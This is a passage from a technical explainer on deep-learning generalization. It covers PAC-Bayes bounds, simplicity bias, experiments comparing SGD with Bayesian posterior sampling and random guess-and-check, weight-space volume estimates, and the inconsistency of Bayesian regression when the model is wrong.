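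The bias also depends on a network's components. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many small architectures and measured the complexity of the resulting functions in three ways, including how rapidly they varied. ReLU networks computed simple functions at every depth and weight size, but with tanh or sine neurons, complexity rose steeply with both. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made the functions simpler. Multiplying activations together, as transformers do in their attention layers, made them more complex. The number of neurons per layer made no difference. They also built an architecture with no preference for low frequencies over high ones, which gradient descent could train but which was practically useless.

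### A bound that holds for any posterior

PAC-Bayes bounds turn a prior of this kind into a limit on the error rate. Let P be any distribution over predictors that someone fixes before seeing the data, and let Q be any distribution over predictors at all. For predictors drawn from Q, write r(Q) for the average error rate on the m training examples and R(Q) for the average error rate on new ones. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* and *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) both use the following form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training sample, every Q satisfies

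kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

On the left, kl(a, b) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities a and b, so if the right-hand side is small, the true error must be close to the training error. KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from the prior P, and it is high if Q concentrates on predictors to which P gives low probability. The term ln(2m/δ) accounts for the confidence level and is usually small.

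The proof shows why no predictor has to be true. Fix one predictor h with true error R. The number k of its training errors follows a binomial distribution. Multiply the probability of each k by exp(m·kl(k/m, R)) and add up the results. All factors containing R cancel, and what remains is

Σ C(m, k) · (k/m)^k · (1 − k/m)^(m−k) ≤ m + 1

because each of the m + 1 terms is itself a binomial probability and so is at most 1. The same limit holds on average over predictors drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the P-average for the actual sample is then at most (m + 1)/δ, except with probability δ. Switching from P to Q uses a general inequality: for any quantity X, the Q-average of X is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the P-average of e^X. Setting X to m·kl(k/m, R), and using the convexity of kl, gives the bound with slightly better constants.

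The argument requires only that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, so the labels can be pure noise. Q enters at the last step, so it can depend on the data in any way and need not be a Bayesian posterior. The bound applies to the average error of single draws from Q. Ensembles, which average the draws' predictions, need sharper "second-order" bounds.

### The bound for networks that fit every example

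Let P(S) be the total prior probability of the functions that make no errors on the training sample S. P(S), also called the marginal likelihood, is the chance that a network with random weights gets every training example right. Let Q* be the prior restricted to these functions, with Q*(f) = P(f)/P(S) for each one. Q* is the Bayesian posterior if the likelihood is 1 for these functions and 0 for all others.

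For every function that fits, the ratio Q*(f)/P(f) is 1/P(S), so KL(Q*‖P) is simply ln(1/P(S)). With zero training error, the left side of the bound becomes −ln(1 − R), and therefore

−ln(1 − R(Q*)) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

If m = 10,000, ln(1/P(S)) = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, then ln(2m/δ) is 12.9, the right side is 1,012.9/9,999 = 0.1013, and the error is at most 1 − e^(−0.1013), or 9.6%. Random weights fit the sample with a probability of only about 10⁻⁴³⁴ in this example, yet the bound is still useful. If the prior gave every labelling of the 10,000 examples the same chance, P(S) would be 2^(−10,000), or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, and the bound would be 50%, the error rate of guessing.

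Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated the bound for networks trained on 10,000 images, with the ten classes merged into two groups of five. Fashion-MNIST, in the table below, contains pictures of clothing in the same format as the MNIST digits.

| Data | Convolutional network: error | Convolutional network: bound | Fully connected network: error | Fully connected network: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
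| MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds are loose, and for CIFAR-10 they are about as high as the error from random guessing. But they rank the data sets almost exactly as the true errors do, and they rise with the true error as more training labels are randomized.

The figures in the table are estimates, because a probability like 10⁻⁴³⁴ is too small to measure by sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues treated the random network as infinitely wide, which makes its outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, and approximated the probability that those outputs have the right signs. On samples of ten images, where direct counting is possible, the Gaussian probabilities agreed very well with those of a finite network. But the approximation for the signs appeared to overestimate probabilities, and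 an overestimate of P(S) makes the bound too low.

The bound is also about Q*, while the errors in the table come from networks trained by SGD. To connect the two, Valle Pérez and colleagues make what they call an informal assumption, that SGD samples the region of zero training error close to uniformly. The general PAC-Bayes bound shows what happens if this is false. For any Q that puts all its probability on functions that fit,

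KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(S)) + KL(Q‖Q*)

If the distribution of functions that SGD finds diverges from the posterior Q* by 100 nats, the bound in the worked example rises from 9.6% to 10.5%. If every run ended at the same function and that function had a posterior probability of e^(−1,000), the bound would be 18.2%. So SGD need not match the posterior exactly, but calculating the bound requires a rough estimate of the divergence. On the seven-input network, two variants of SGD found individual functions about as often as the posterior predicts, but the divergence for image classifiers is unknown.

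The error bounds depend on the variance of the weights in the prior. In an appendix, Valle Pérez and colleagues report that when they used the variance they measured in trained networks, which was ten times smaller, every bound exceeded 50%. They suggest that SGD may favour good solutions more strongly than random sampling does. If so, the prior would explain only part of why trained networks predict well.

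### Whether simplicity is the right bias

One could object that "simple" has no meaning independent of the architecture. A function's Lempel–Ziv complexity changes with the order in which its inputs are listed. Mingard and colleagues also note that, by the no-free-lunch theorems, all learners do equally badly when averaged over every possible target, so a bias that helps on some targets must hurt on others.

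Teney and colleagues found targets of the second kind. Their networks had to decide whether the sum of a list of whole numbers, modulo M, was at most M/2. A smaller M makes the answer change more often as the sum grows. A ReLU network learned the task for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4 it could reach perfect training accuracy but failed on new examples. Some networks with other kinds of neurons solved all three versions after the researchers tuned them towards higher complexity.

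The PAC-Bayes bound survives this objection because it depends on P(S), not on any definition of simplicity. If the architecture suits the target badly, P(S) is tiny and the bound is close to 50%. But the objection does limit what the bound explains. The bound of 13.4% for MNIST corresponds to a P(S) of roughly e^(−1,400), compared with e^(−6,931) under the uniform prior. Random convolutional networks therefore produce the digit labels vastly more often than an unbiased prior would, and this depends as much on the handwritten digits as on the networks.

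*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best achievable guarantee depends only on how much prior probability falls on predictors at each level of training error. A good bound therefore requires a prior that already favours good predictors, and the theory does not explain where such a prior comes from.

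The simple solution may also be a shortcut. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems that have puzzled engineers for decades are unlikely to have trivial solutions, so a simple network that appears to solve one is probably relying on superficial features. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images in which both a digit and a band of colour indicated the right answer. Networks with a bias towards low complexity relied on the colour. PAC-Bayes bounds do not guard against this, because they only cover new examples from the training distribution, where the colour still indicates the right answer.

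### From image classifiers to language models

A bound is vacuous if it guarantees no better performance than guessing. According to Picard-Weibel and colleagues, Dziugaite and Roy published the first non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks in 2017. Those bounds apply to networks whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution, which Dziugaite and Roy chose by minimizing the bound. Later researchers got tighter bounds on MNIST and CIFAR by training the prior on part of the data. Picard-Weibel and colleagues object that these bounds are usually close to what one would get by training on that part of the data and testing on the rest.

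Compression gives a bound for one definite network, with no assumption about how training found it. If h makes no training errors, *Generalization bounds for deep learning* gives

R(h) ≤ [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / m

If we fix a code for networks in advance, we can set P(h) = 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the number of bits needed to write h in that code. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing at most 10% error requires a network that fits in about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. For a million uncompressed 32-bit weights, the bound is more than 2,000, which is meaningless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Such bounds are useful only when the network can be compressed drastically or there is a great deal of data.

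For a language model, one way to keep the network's size out of the bound is to fix the weights and choose only a prompt. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that even this can give vacuous bounds if the prior is uninformative. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about e²¹⁶ prompts of 20 tokens. If all are equally likely beforehand and there are 100 examples, the standard allowance for the gap between training and true error is √((216 + 3)/200), which is more than 1. A prior that gave the chosen prompt a probability of e⁻⁴⁰ would lower the allowance to 0.46, which is still large but no longer vacuous. The paper therefore develops bounds with more informative priors.

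*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the log loss of whole language models. It measures complexity by the number of features active in a model's internal representations, on the order of 10,000, instead of by the number of parameters. For GPT-2 Small, the measured loss was 7.37 bits per token and the bound was 14.84, compared with 15.62 for guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. For the larger Gemma-2B, the loss was 6.43 bits, the bound 13.60 and the guessing baseline 17.97. When the calibration sample shrank from 200,000 to 32,000, the bound for GPT-2 rose to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it exceeds the guessing baseline. Gemma's bound rose to 15.42 bits, still below its baseline.

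These bounds are non-vacuous but weak. A loss of 14.84 bits is equivalent to choosing the next token from about 29,000 equally likely candidates, while the measured loss is equivalent to choosing from about 165. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the search for such bounds to models that learn from automatically checked answers.

### Low error and nearly the lowest error

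All the bounds so far limit a predictor's own error, which is different from the agnostic promise of coming close to the best predictor in the class. If a bound guarantees at most 45% error, the best predictor might err on 44% of examples or on 20%. (A low bound does both jobs, because an error below 10% is always within ten percentage points of the best.)

The difference matters most when no predictor is perfect. Suppose 20% of all labels are flipped at random, in both the training data and new data, and the best predictor in the class gets every unflipped label right, so its error rate is 20%. Q* contains only functions that also reproduce the flipped training labels. One such function gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. Even if the two images always belong to the same class, this function is wrong whenever exactly one of their labels is flipped, which happens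 in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of cases.

A Gibbs posterior avoids this by tolerating some training errors. It gives each predictor h a weight proportional to P(h)·exp(−r(h)/λ), where r(h) is the training error rate and λ sets how strongly errors count. It resembles Bayes' rule with the training error in place of the negative log likelihood. Picard-Weibel and colleagues show that it is the distribution Q that minimizes the right side of another PAC-Bayes bound, due to Catoni, for losses between 0 and 1:

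R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + λ·KL(Q‖P) + λ·ln(1/δ) + 1/(8mλ)

They consider an example with two predictors, equal prior weights and 500 training examples. One predictor is always right, and the other is wrong half the time. With λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the Gibbs posterior is guaranteed an error of at most 6.2%, although the prior's average training error is 25%.

The agnostic promise follows in two steps. Let h* be the best predictor in the class and OPT its true error. Since the Gibbs posterior minimizes the right side, its value there is no higher than that of the distribution that always picks h*, for which KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h*)). And by Hoeffding's inequality, the training error of h* exceeds OPT by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), except with probability δ. Write A for ln(1/P(h*)) + ln(1/δ). With the best choice of λ, which is 1/√(8mA), the result is

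R(Gibbs) ≤ OPT + √(A/(2m)) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Nothing here requires OPT to be small. For a million equally weighted predictors, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.025, a draw from the Gibbs posterior has an expected error within 4.3 percentage points of the best. If ln(1/P(h*)) is 1,000 instead, as it might be for a network, the margin is 24 points, and getting it down to 5 takes about 226,000 examples.

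As λ goes to zero, the Gibbs posterior approaches Q* whenever some function fits the sample, and the term 1/(8mλ) grows without limit, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Bayes' rule is the case where r is the average log loss and λ = 1/m. Catoni's bound does not cover this case because log loss is unbounded. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) proves a bound for a family of unbounded losses and shows that, with log loss, minimizing PAC-Bayes bounds amounts to maximizing the marginal likelihood.

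Replacing the Gibbs posterior with any other distribution Q, including the one SGD produces, raises the right side of Catoni's bound by exactly λ times the divergence of Q from the Gibbs posterior. In the network example with 10,000 examples, each nat of divergence adds about 0.01 percentage points. SGD would therefore have almost as strong a guarantee if it ended at each function about as often as the Gibbs posterior selects it.

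## Functions found by SGD compared with functions found by random sampling

Researchers can estimate how often SGD ends at each function by training the same network many times from different random weights and counting the results. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard and colleagues did this for up to a million training runs and compared the counts with each function's posterior probability.

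Two runs would almost never give the same label to every possible image, so Mingard and colleagues fixed a set of 100 test images and defined a function as a labelling of those images. They used yes-or-no labels (for MNIST, whether the digit is odd), so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. P_SGD(f) is the share of runs that end at f. Each run starts from new random weights and stops after the first pass through the data in which the network gets every training image right.

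The posterior probability P_B(f) is the chance that a network with random weights computes f, given that the network fits the training data. Almost no random network fits 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues used a neural-network Gaussian process to estimate P_B(f), the same infinite-width approximation that Valle Pérez and colleagues used.

### Random networks of infinite width

To see why the outputs become Gaussian, consider a network with one hidden layer of W ReLU neurons, where r is the ReLU function and all the weights u and v are independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

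f(x) = [v₁·r(u₁·x) + … + v_W·r(u_W·x)] / √W

For any fixed set of images, the outputs are sums of many independent terms. By the central limit theorem, their joint distribution approaches a Gaussian as W grows. Its mean is zero, and its covariances depend only on the images. If two images, as lists of pixel values, are at an angle α to each other, the correlation between their outputs is

[sin α + (π − α) cos α] / π

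This is 1 for identical images, 0.61 at 60 degrees and 0.32 at 90 degrees. Deeper networks require repeating the calculation layer by layer.

With a Gaussian prior, Bayes' rule can be solved exactly for networks trained on squared error. Mingard and colleagues coded the labels as +1 and −1 and treated each training label as the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.002. Suppose the outputs are scaled to have variance 1, and there is one training image, labeled +1, and one test image at 60 degrees to it. Before training, the test image's output is positive with probability 50%. After conditioning on the training label, the output has mean 0.61 and variance 0.63, so it is positive with probability 78%. With 10,000 training images, the same formulas require inverting a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix. Sampling a function means drawing the outputs for the 100 test images together and keeping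 only their signs.

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the log loss of the correct label. For these networks, Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with Q*, the posterior from the PAC-Bayes bounds, which uses a likelihood of either 0 or 1. Q* has no exact formula, and the approximation they used tends to underestimate its probabilities. To correct this, they multiplied all the probabilities by a constant, which was 3.59 for the main MNIST network but about 115,000 for an LSTM that classified film reviews. The cross-entropy results therefore mainly test relative probabilities.

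### A million runs on MNIST

The main test used squared error and a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Mingard and colleagues trained it a million times on the same 10,000 images and drew a million functions from the posterior. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. A function's probability under SGD typically differed from its posterior probability by less than a factor of ten, although the average function has a probability of only 10⁻³⁰. The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

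However, the 913 functions are not separate pieces of evidence. In an appendix, Mingard and colleagues show that a few hard images cause most of the errors, and that errors on different images are nearly independent. Multiplying the error rates of individual images reproduces the probabilities of whole functions quite accurately. Ten ambiguous images, each classified correctly or incorrectly, are enough to produce 1,024 functions, so much of the agreement between SGD and the posterior may come from both tending to misclassify the same few digits.

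A low error rate doesn't guarantee this much overlap. Mingard and colleagues also sampled from the neural tangent kernel, a model of gradient descent in an infinitely wide network with infinitely small steps. Its mean error, 1.69%, lay between the other two. But the functions found in ten million samples covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs, a worse match than the posterior, which involves no training.

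This result helps estimate how much the PAC-Bayes bounds weaken as SGD's distribution diverges from the posterior. A factor of ten is 2.3 nats, so the divergence on these 100 images is probably of that order or less. The bound depends on the divergence over all images, which can only be larger. If errors on different images are independent, 10,000 images would give a divergence of up to about 230 nats. A divergence of 230 nats would raise the bound in the earlier example from 9.6% to 11.7%.

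### Other networks, optimizers and batch sizes

The match varies between data sets. In the table, "shared functions" are those that appeared among both the trained networks and the posterior draws. All four tests used squared error. Adam and Adadelta are variants of SGD that adapt the step size for each weight.

| Test | Mean error, trained networks | Mean error, posterior | Trained networks at shared functions | Posterior draws at shared functions |
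|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, SGD | 1.88% | 1.61% | 97.70% | 99.96% |
| Ionosphere measurements, fully connected, Adam | 4.59% | 5.41% | 99.8% | 43.1% |
| Film reviews, LSTM, Adadelta | 5.22% | 5.04% | 77.0% | 54.1% |
| MNIST with 20% of training labels randomized | 13.4% | 5.80% | 24.3% | 99.3% |

The LSTM figures come from only 2,200 training runs, so the small sample explains part of the missing overlap. On Fashion-MNIST, training a convolutional network produced the same function more than 99% of the time, and the posterior also gave that function more than 99% of the probability. The two agree, but there is little to compare when one function dominates both.

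With 1,000 MNIST training images instead of 10,000, only about 40% of runs with Adagrad, another variant of SGD, found a function that also appeared in the posterior sample. The correlation grew stronger as the training set grew.

Mingard and colleagues call the differences between optimizers second-order effects, because they are small compared with the 30 orders of magnitude between a typical function and a probable one. They still matter to someone who wants a low error rate. With cross-entropy and batches of 128, the mean error on the same 100 images was 1.02% for RMSprop, 1.23% for Adadelta, 2.20% for Adam and 2.63% for Adagrad. The posterior is the same for all four, so it cannot explain why one optimizer makes more than twice as many errors as another.

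Batch size had about as large an effect. For Adam, the error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate with batches of 512 lowered the error to 2.14% and made the probabilities of the most common functions almost the same as with batches of 128. This agrees with Smith and Le's finding that the ratio of learning rate to batch size determines the strength of the noise. But when Mingard and colleagues trained with squared error, larger batches did better, so stronger noise does not always help.

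Why should training find functions in roughly the proportions that random sampling does? Mingard and colleagues suggest that a function which fills a large volume of weight space is also easy to reach from random starting weights. If volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, this effect should outweigh most details of the optimizer. The argument does not require SGD to reach a stationary state, which is just as well, since these runs stop as soon as the training error reaches zero. (For some linear models the match is exact.)

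### An experiment with no wrong model

The main experiments contain no misspecification. The network can express every labelling of the images, and the likelihood assumes that the training labels are exact, which is essentially true for MNIST digits. A learner that picks the best predictor in the class would also do well on this task, so the results cannot show what SGD does when even the best available predictor makes errors.

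The test with randomized labels comes closer, and there the match largely disappears. Some function still fits all the training labels, but the likelihood is now wrong, because its noise variance of 0.002 (a standard deviation of 0.045) puts a label with the wrong sign about 45 standard deviations from the correct value. SGD found nearly all the functions that the posterior favours, but three quarters of its runs ended at functions that never appeared among the posterior draws, and its error rate was more than twice theirs.

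Mingard and colleagues attribute this to the posterior's weaker bias. When labels are noisy, no small set of functions dominates, and other features of training determine which function SGD finds. The explanation is plausible, but it means the match is best when the data leave little doubt about the answer. One experiment with 50 test images can't show how the match changes under other kinds of misspecification.

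The experiments have other limits. All the labels are binary, and the test sets are small because doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of training runs needed. The networks are wide, and their results are compared with the posterior of an infinitely wide network. Mingard and colleagues could sample the posterior directly only for the seven-input network, where SGD with cross-entropy found the most likely function about twice as often as the posterior predicts.

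### Guess-and-check

Guess-and-check avoids the infinite-width approximation by drawing random weights for an ordinary network until a draw fits the training data. It samples exactly from the posterior with the 0–1 likelihood, but it is extremely slow. If a random network were equally likely to produce every labelling, fitting 16 images from two classes would take about 65,000 draws on average, and fitting 32 would take about four billion.

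Researchers test the volume hypothesis with guess-and-check, a method that picks at random among the weight settings with zero training error. According to the hypothesis, most of these settings, by volume, predict well on new data. If so, guess-and-check should do about as well as SGD.

Chiang and colleagues proposed the hypothesis after finding in 2023 that networks found by guess-and-check had about the same test error as networks trained with SGD to the same training loss. They normalized the loss by the size of the weights, because scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that already fits its data lowers the loss. Teney and colleagues reproduced the result with squared error instead of cross-entropy, but could not reproduce it with their own architecture, which has no bias toward simple functions. This suggests that random sampling succeeds because the prior is biased toward simple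 functions.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argue that Chiang and colleagues put SGD at a disadvantage by drawing every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. This choice doesn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU layer by a positive constant changes the size of the outputs but not which class the network predicts. It strongly affects SGD because large weights produce large outputs, so once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss is already close to zero and the gradient nearly vanishes. Training effectively stops while some training images are still close to the decision boundary.

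Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 2,000 small convolutional networks for each method, all of which fit 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With Chiang and colleagues' initial weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess-and-check. When each layer's initial weights were scaled to its width, as is standard, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same. After a single pass through the data, SGD's normalized losses were similar to those of guess-and-check, but SGD networks were still more accurate at the same loss.

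They also found that widening the networks improved SGD but had little effect on guess-and-check, while deepening them made both worse. Peleg and Hein conclude that width helps because of SGD's own bias. For networks this small, with this little data, their results are strong evidence against the volume hypothesis. Guess-and-check is too slow to test whether this holds with hundreds of examples.

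### Counting binary networks

Yang and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion by another method. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), Yang's group used techniques from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space has a given training loss and test performance. In many models, most of the volume with low training loss had test performance similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the advantage over SGD disappeared when the network was wide enough.

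Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples and Yang and colleagues had used far more, so Pakman and colleagues studied sizes in between, with 30, 300 and 600 examples from ten classes. To make counting the networks possible, they allowed each weight only two values, +1 and −1. Their base model has 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 possible networks. They wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of these networks that get A training examples and Q test examples right.

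They estimated g with the Wang–Landau algorithm, which comes from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through the networks while keeping a running estimate of g:

1. Start with the same estimate for every pair (A, Q).
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (three to nine in these experiments) and measure the new network's accuracies.
3. Move to the new network with probability g(old pair)/g(new pair), or with certainty if this ratio exceeds 1. Otherwise, stay put.
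4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, which starts at about 2.7.
5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f by its square root and start counting visits again.

The walk would visit pairs with many networks more often, but step 3 makes moves to such pairs less likely in proportion to the estimate of g. If the estimate is correct, the two effects cancel and the walk visits every pair equally often. The algorithm stops once f is so close to 1 that further visits hardly change the estimate. Although Pakman and colleagues covered only networks with at most five training errors and a range of test accuracy around the peak, their largest run took 645 hours.

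Among networks with no training errors, the number with a given test accuracy drops steeply on both sides of the most common accuracy. A network sampled at random from this group would almost certainly have an accuracy near the most common one, so Pakman and colleagues use that value as the accuracy of random sampling. The table shows the results for the base model. Gradient descent computes each gradient on the full training set, and SGD uses batches.

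| Data set | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, the advantage of gradient descent over random sampling shrinks from 30.2 percentage points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. Pakman and colleagues found a similar decline in a deeper model and a wider one. They conclude that SGD's own bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

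Both gradient methods still beat random sampling by at least 5.4 points for every model, data set and sample size. Most of the decline in the advantage happened between 30 and 300 examples. From 300 to 600, SGD's advantage grew slightly in three of the six combinations of model and data set, but SGD's accuracy varied so much between runs that these small changes mean little.

The gap in accuracy must also shrink if both methods approach 100%. For the base model on MNIST, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 training examples (71.5% against 41.3%) and 2.2 times as many with 600 (25.0% against 11.5%). This ratio rises for all three models on MNIST but falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST, so it is unclear from these data whether random sampling would catch up with gradient descent if the training set were larger.

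The results suggest that training's advantage does not come from batch noise. Full-batch gradient descent, which has no such noise, was more accurate than SGD in 16 of 18 comparisons. Pakman and colleagues caution that networks with binary weights differ from ordinary ones. Gradient training of binary networks also needs a workaround, because weights that can only be +1 or −1 cannot change in small steps.

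### The volume around one trained network

The number of ordinary, real-valued networks that behave like a given one is harder to estimate. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from the trained weights and move in a random direction until the network's predictions differ from the original ones by an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats. They measure this distance, r, in many directions. With n weights, the volume of the region within these distances is proportional to the average of rⁿ. They weight the region by the distribution of initial weights to turn its volume into a probability.

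For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability that a random draw lands in this region is about one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits ordinarily used to store an uncompressed weight. Either the estimated probability is much too low or the trained weights lie where the initial distribution puts very little probability.

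There is good reason to suspect that the volume estimate is too low. With 31 million weights, a direction that is 1% longer contributes about 10^134,000 times as much to the average, so nearly all the volume can lie in rare long directions that a sample of a few thousand will miss. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flatter directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how accurate their estimates are.

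Their comparisons between networks may be more reliable than the absolute figures. They trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by also rewarding it for errors on a separate set of images, so that it fit its training data but predicted badly on new images. The poisoned network ended up with the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But its volume was larger for much of training, and fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit.

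This shows that networks that generalize badly can occupy less volume, but not that SGD finds networks in proportion to their volume. Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample from the Bayesian posterior. They find it more plausible that SGD ends up in each low-loss region about as often as the region's prior volume predicts, even if its distribution within the region differs from the posterior. Testing this would require measuring the volume of the starting weights that lead to a given trained network, which they leave to future work.

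### How width and depth change a random fit

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the answer depends on the architecture. The paper studies matrix factorization, a simplified model of a neural network in which the task is to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a few measurements, each a weighted sum of its entries. A matrix of rank one is a column times a row, so a 5 × 5 matrix of rank one depends on 9 numbers instead of 25. The learner writes its guess as a product of d weight matrices, which act as layers, and may apply an activation function after each one. The width is the inner dimension of these matrices.

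In their first theorem, Alexander and colleagues prove that guess-and-check gets worse as the width grows, until it is no better than drawing one set of weights and ignoring the data. The reason is again the central limit theorem, which makes the entries of the random matrix independent Gaussian variables when the factorization is very wide. They test the learner on measurements orthogonal to the training measurements, and for such a matrix the test and training results are statistically independent. A random matrix that fits the training data is therefore no more likely to pass the test than any other. For a two-layer linear factorization, by contrast, earlier researchers proved that gradient descent from small initial weights recovers the matrix under suitable conditions.

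A Gaussian process can only generalize through correlations between outputs. The theorem assumes an activation function for which f(−x) = −f(x), such as tanh or no activation at all, which makes the relevant correlations zero. Mingard and colleagues' infinitely wide networks predicted well, which seems to conflict with the theorem, but images of the same digit resemble each other, and the outputs of a ReLU network have a correlation of 0.32 even when its inputs are at 90 degrees to each other.

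The second theorem is that guess-and-check improves with depth. When many random matrices are multiplied, one direction grows much faster than the others, so the product is close to a matrix of rank one. If the unknown matrix also has rank one, nearly every random product that fits the measurements is close to the unknown matrix, and as the depth d increases, the probability of failure falls in proportion to 1/d. The bias toward rank one helps because the target has rank one, just as a bias toward simplicity helps when the target is simple. The theorem covers only linear factorizations with a rescaled Gaussian prior.

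Alexander and colleagues confirmed both trends in experiments with 5 × 5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements. They note that the width theorem assumes the permitted training error stays fixed as the width grows, so it does not rule out better results if wider networks must fit the training data more closely.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves an error bound for ordinary ReLU networks whose weights are drawn uniformly from all settings that fit the data. If a much smaller network of width w can fit the data, a large network with D layers of width W can imitate it using w neurons in each layer. Only the weights leading into those neurons, about wWD of them, affect the output, so the rest can take almost any value. With W = 1,000, D = 5 and w = 10, about 50,000 of the 5 million weights matter. The prior probability of fitting the data is therefore much higher than the total number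 of weights would suggest, which lowers the error bound.

The resulting error bound is proportional to wdWD/n, apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the depth of the small network and n is the number of examples. The bound still grows with W, so for a fixed amount of data it becomes useless for very wide networks. This is consistent with Alexander and colleagues' theorem.

Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to corrupt some of the training labels, which the network must still fit. Their proof constructs a network that computes the true function but adds a narrow spike at each corrupted example. The spikes hardly affect predictions on new inputs, but each one requires extra neurons, which reduces the volume of such networks. If a fraction ε of the labels is corrupt, the error bound is of order Wε. For a network of width 1,000 with 1% of its labels corrupted, this is 10, so the bound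 is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Madhow and Wang prove a further result for true functions that no network can approximate closely everywhere. Both results are for a uniformly random fit, so they would apply to SGD only if it chose among the fits in roughly the same way.

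## When Bayes' rule fails under a wrong model: regression with uneven noise

Even if SGD ended at each function with exactly its posterior probability, its predictions would only be as good as the posterior's. When the class is misspecified, those predictions can stay poor even after many observations. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show this for linear regression, one of the simplest statistical models.

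### Adding points that have no noise

The learner predicts a number Y from inputs X₁, X₂, … with the model

Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + … + βₚXₚ + noise

where the noise is normal and has the same variance σ² at every input. The learner doesn't know how many inputs matter, so the class contains the models for every p from 0 to 50. The priors on p, the coefficients and σ² are standard ones.

Grünwald and van Ommen generated each example by tossing a fair coin. On heads, the inputs and the output Y are all 0. On tails, the inputs are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and Y is 0.1(X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄) plus normal noise of variance 1/20. The class is therefore wrong about the noise, which is zero for half the examples, but right about how the average of Y depends on the inputs. The best-in-class predictor has the four correct slopes and a noise variance of 1/40, the average of 0 and 1/20.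 It has the lowest log loss and the lowest squared error (0.025) in the class. In a control experiment, every example was drawn as on tails but with noise variance 1/40, so the class contained the true distribution.

In the control, Bayesian averaging did very well, and raising the maximum p from 50 to 100 made practically no difference. With the easy points, the posterior moved to larger and larger models as data accumulated. According to the longer 2014 preprint of Grünwald and van Ommen's paper, the squared error of Bayesian averaging, averaged over time, was about three times that of the best model until the sample reached 100. This puts it at roughly 0.075, whereas always predicting 0 would give 0.045. The Bayesian predictions were also overconfident, implying a smaller squared error than they had.

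The posterior did recover at much larger sample sizes, but recovery took longer with a maximum p of 100 than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that with no maximum the posterior would probably never recover. They can't run that experiment, and they say plainly that their results are not a proof. (The curves are averages over 30 runs.)

### How a mixture of bad models beats the best one

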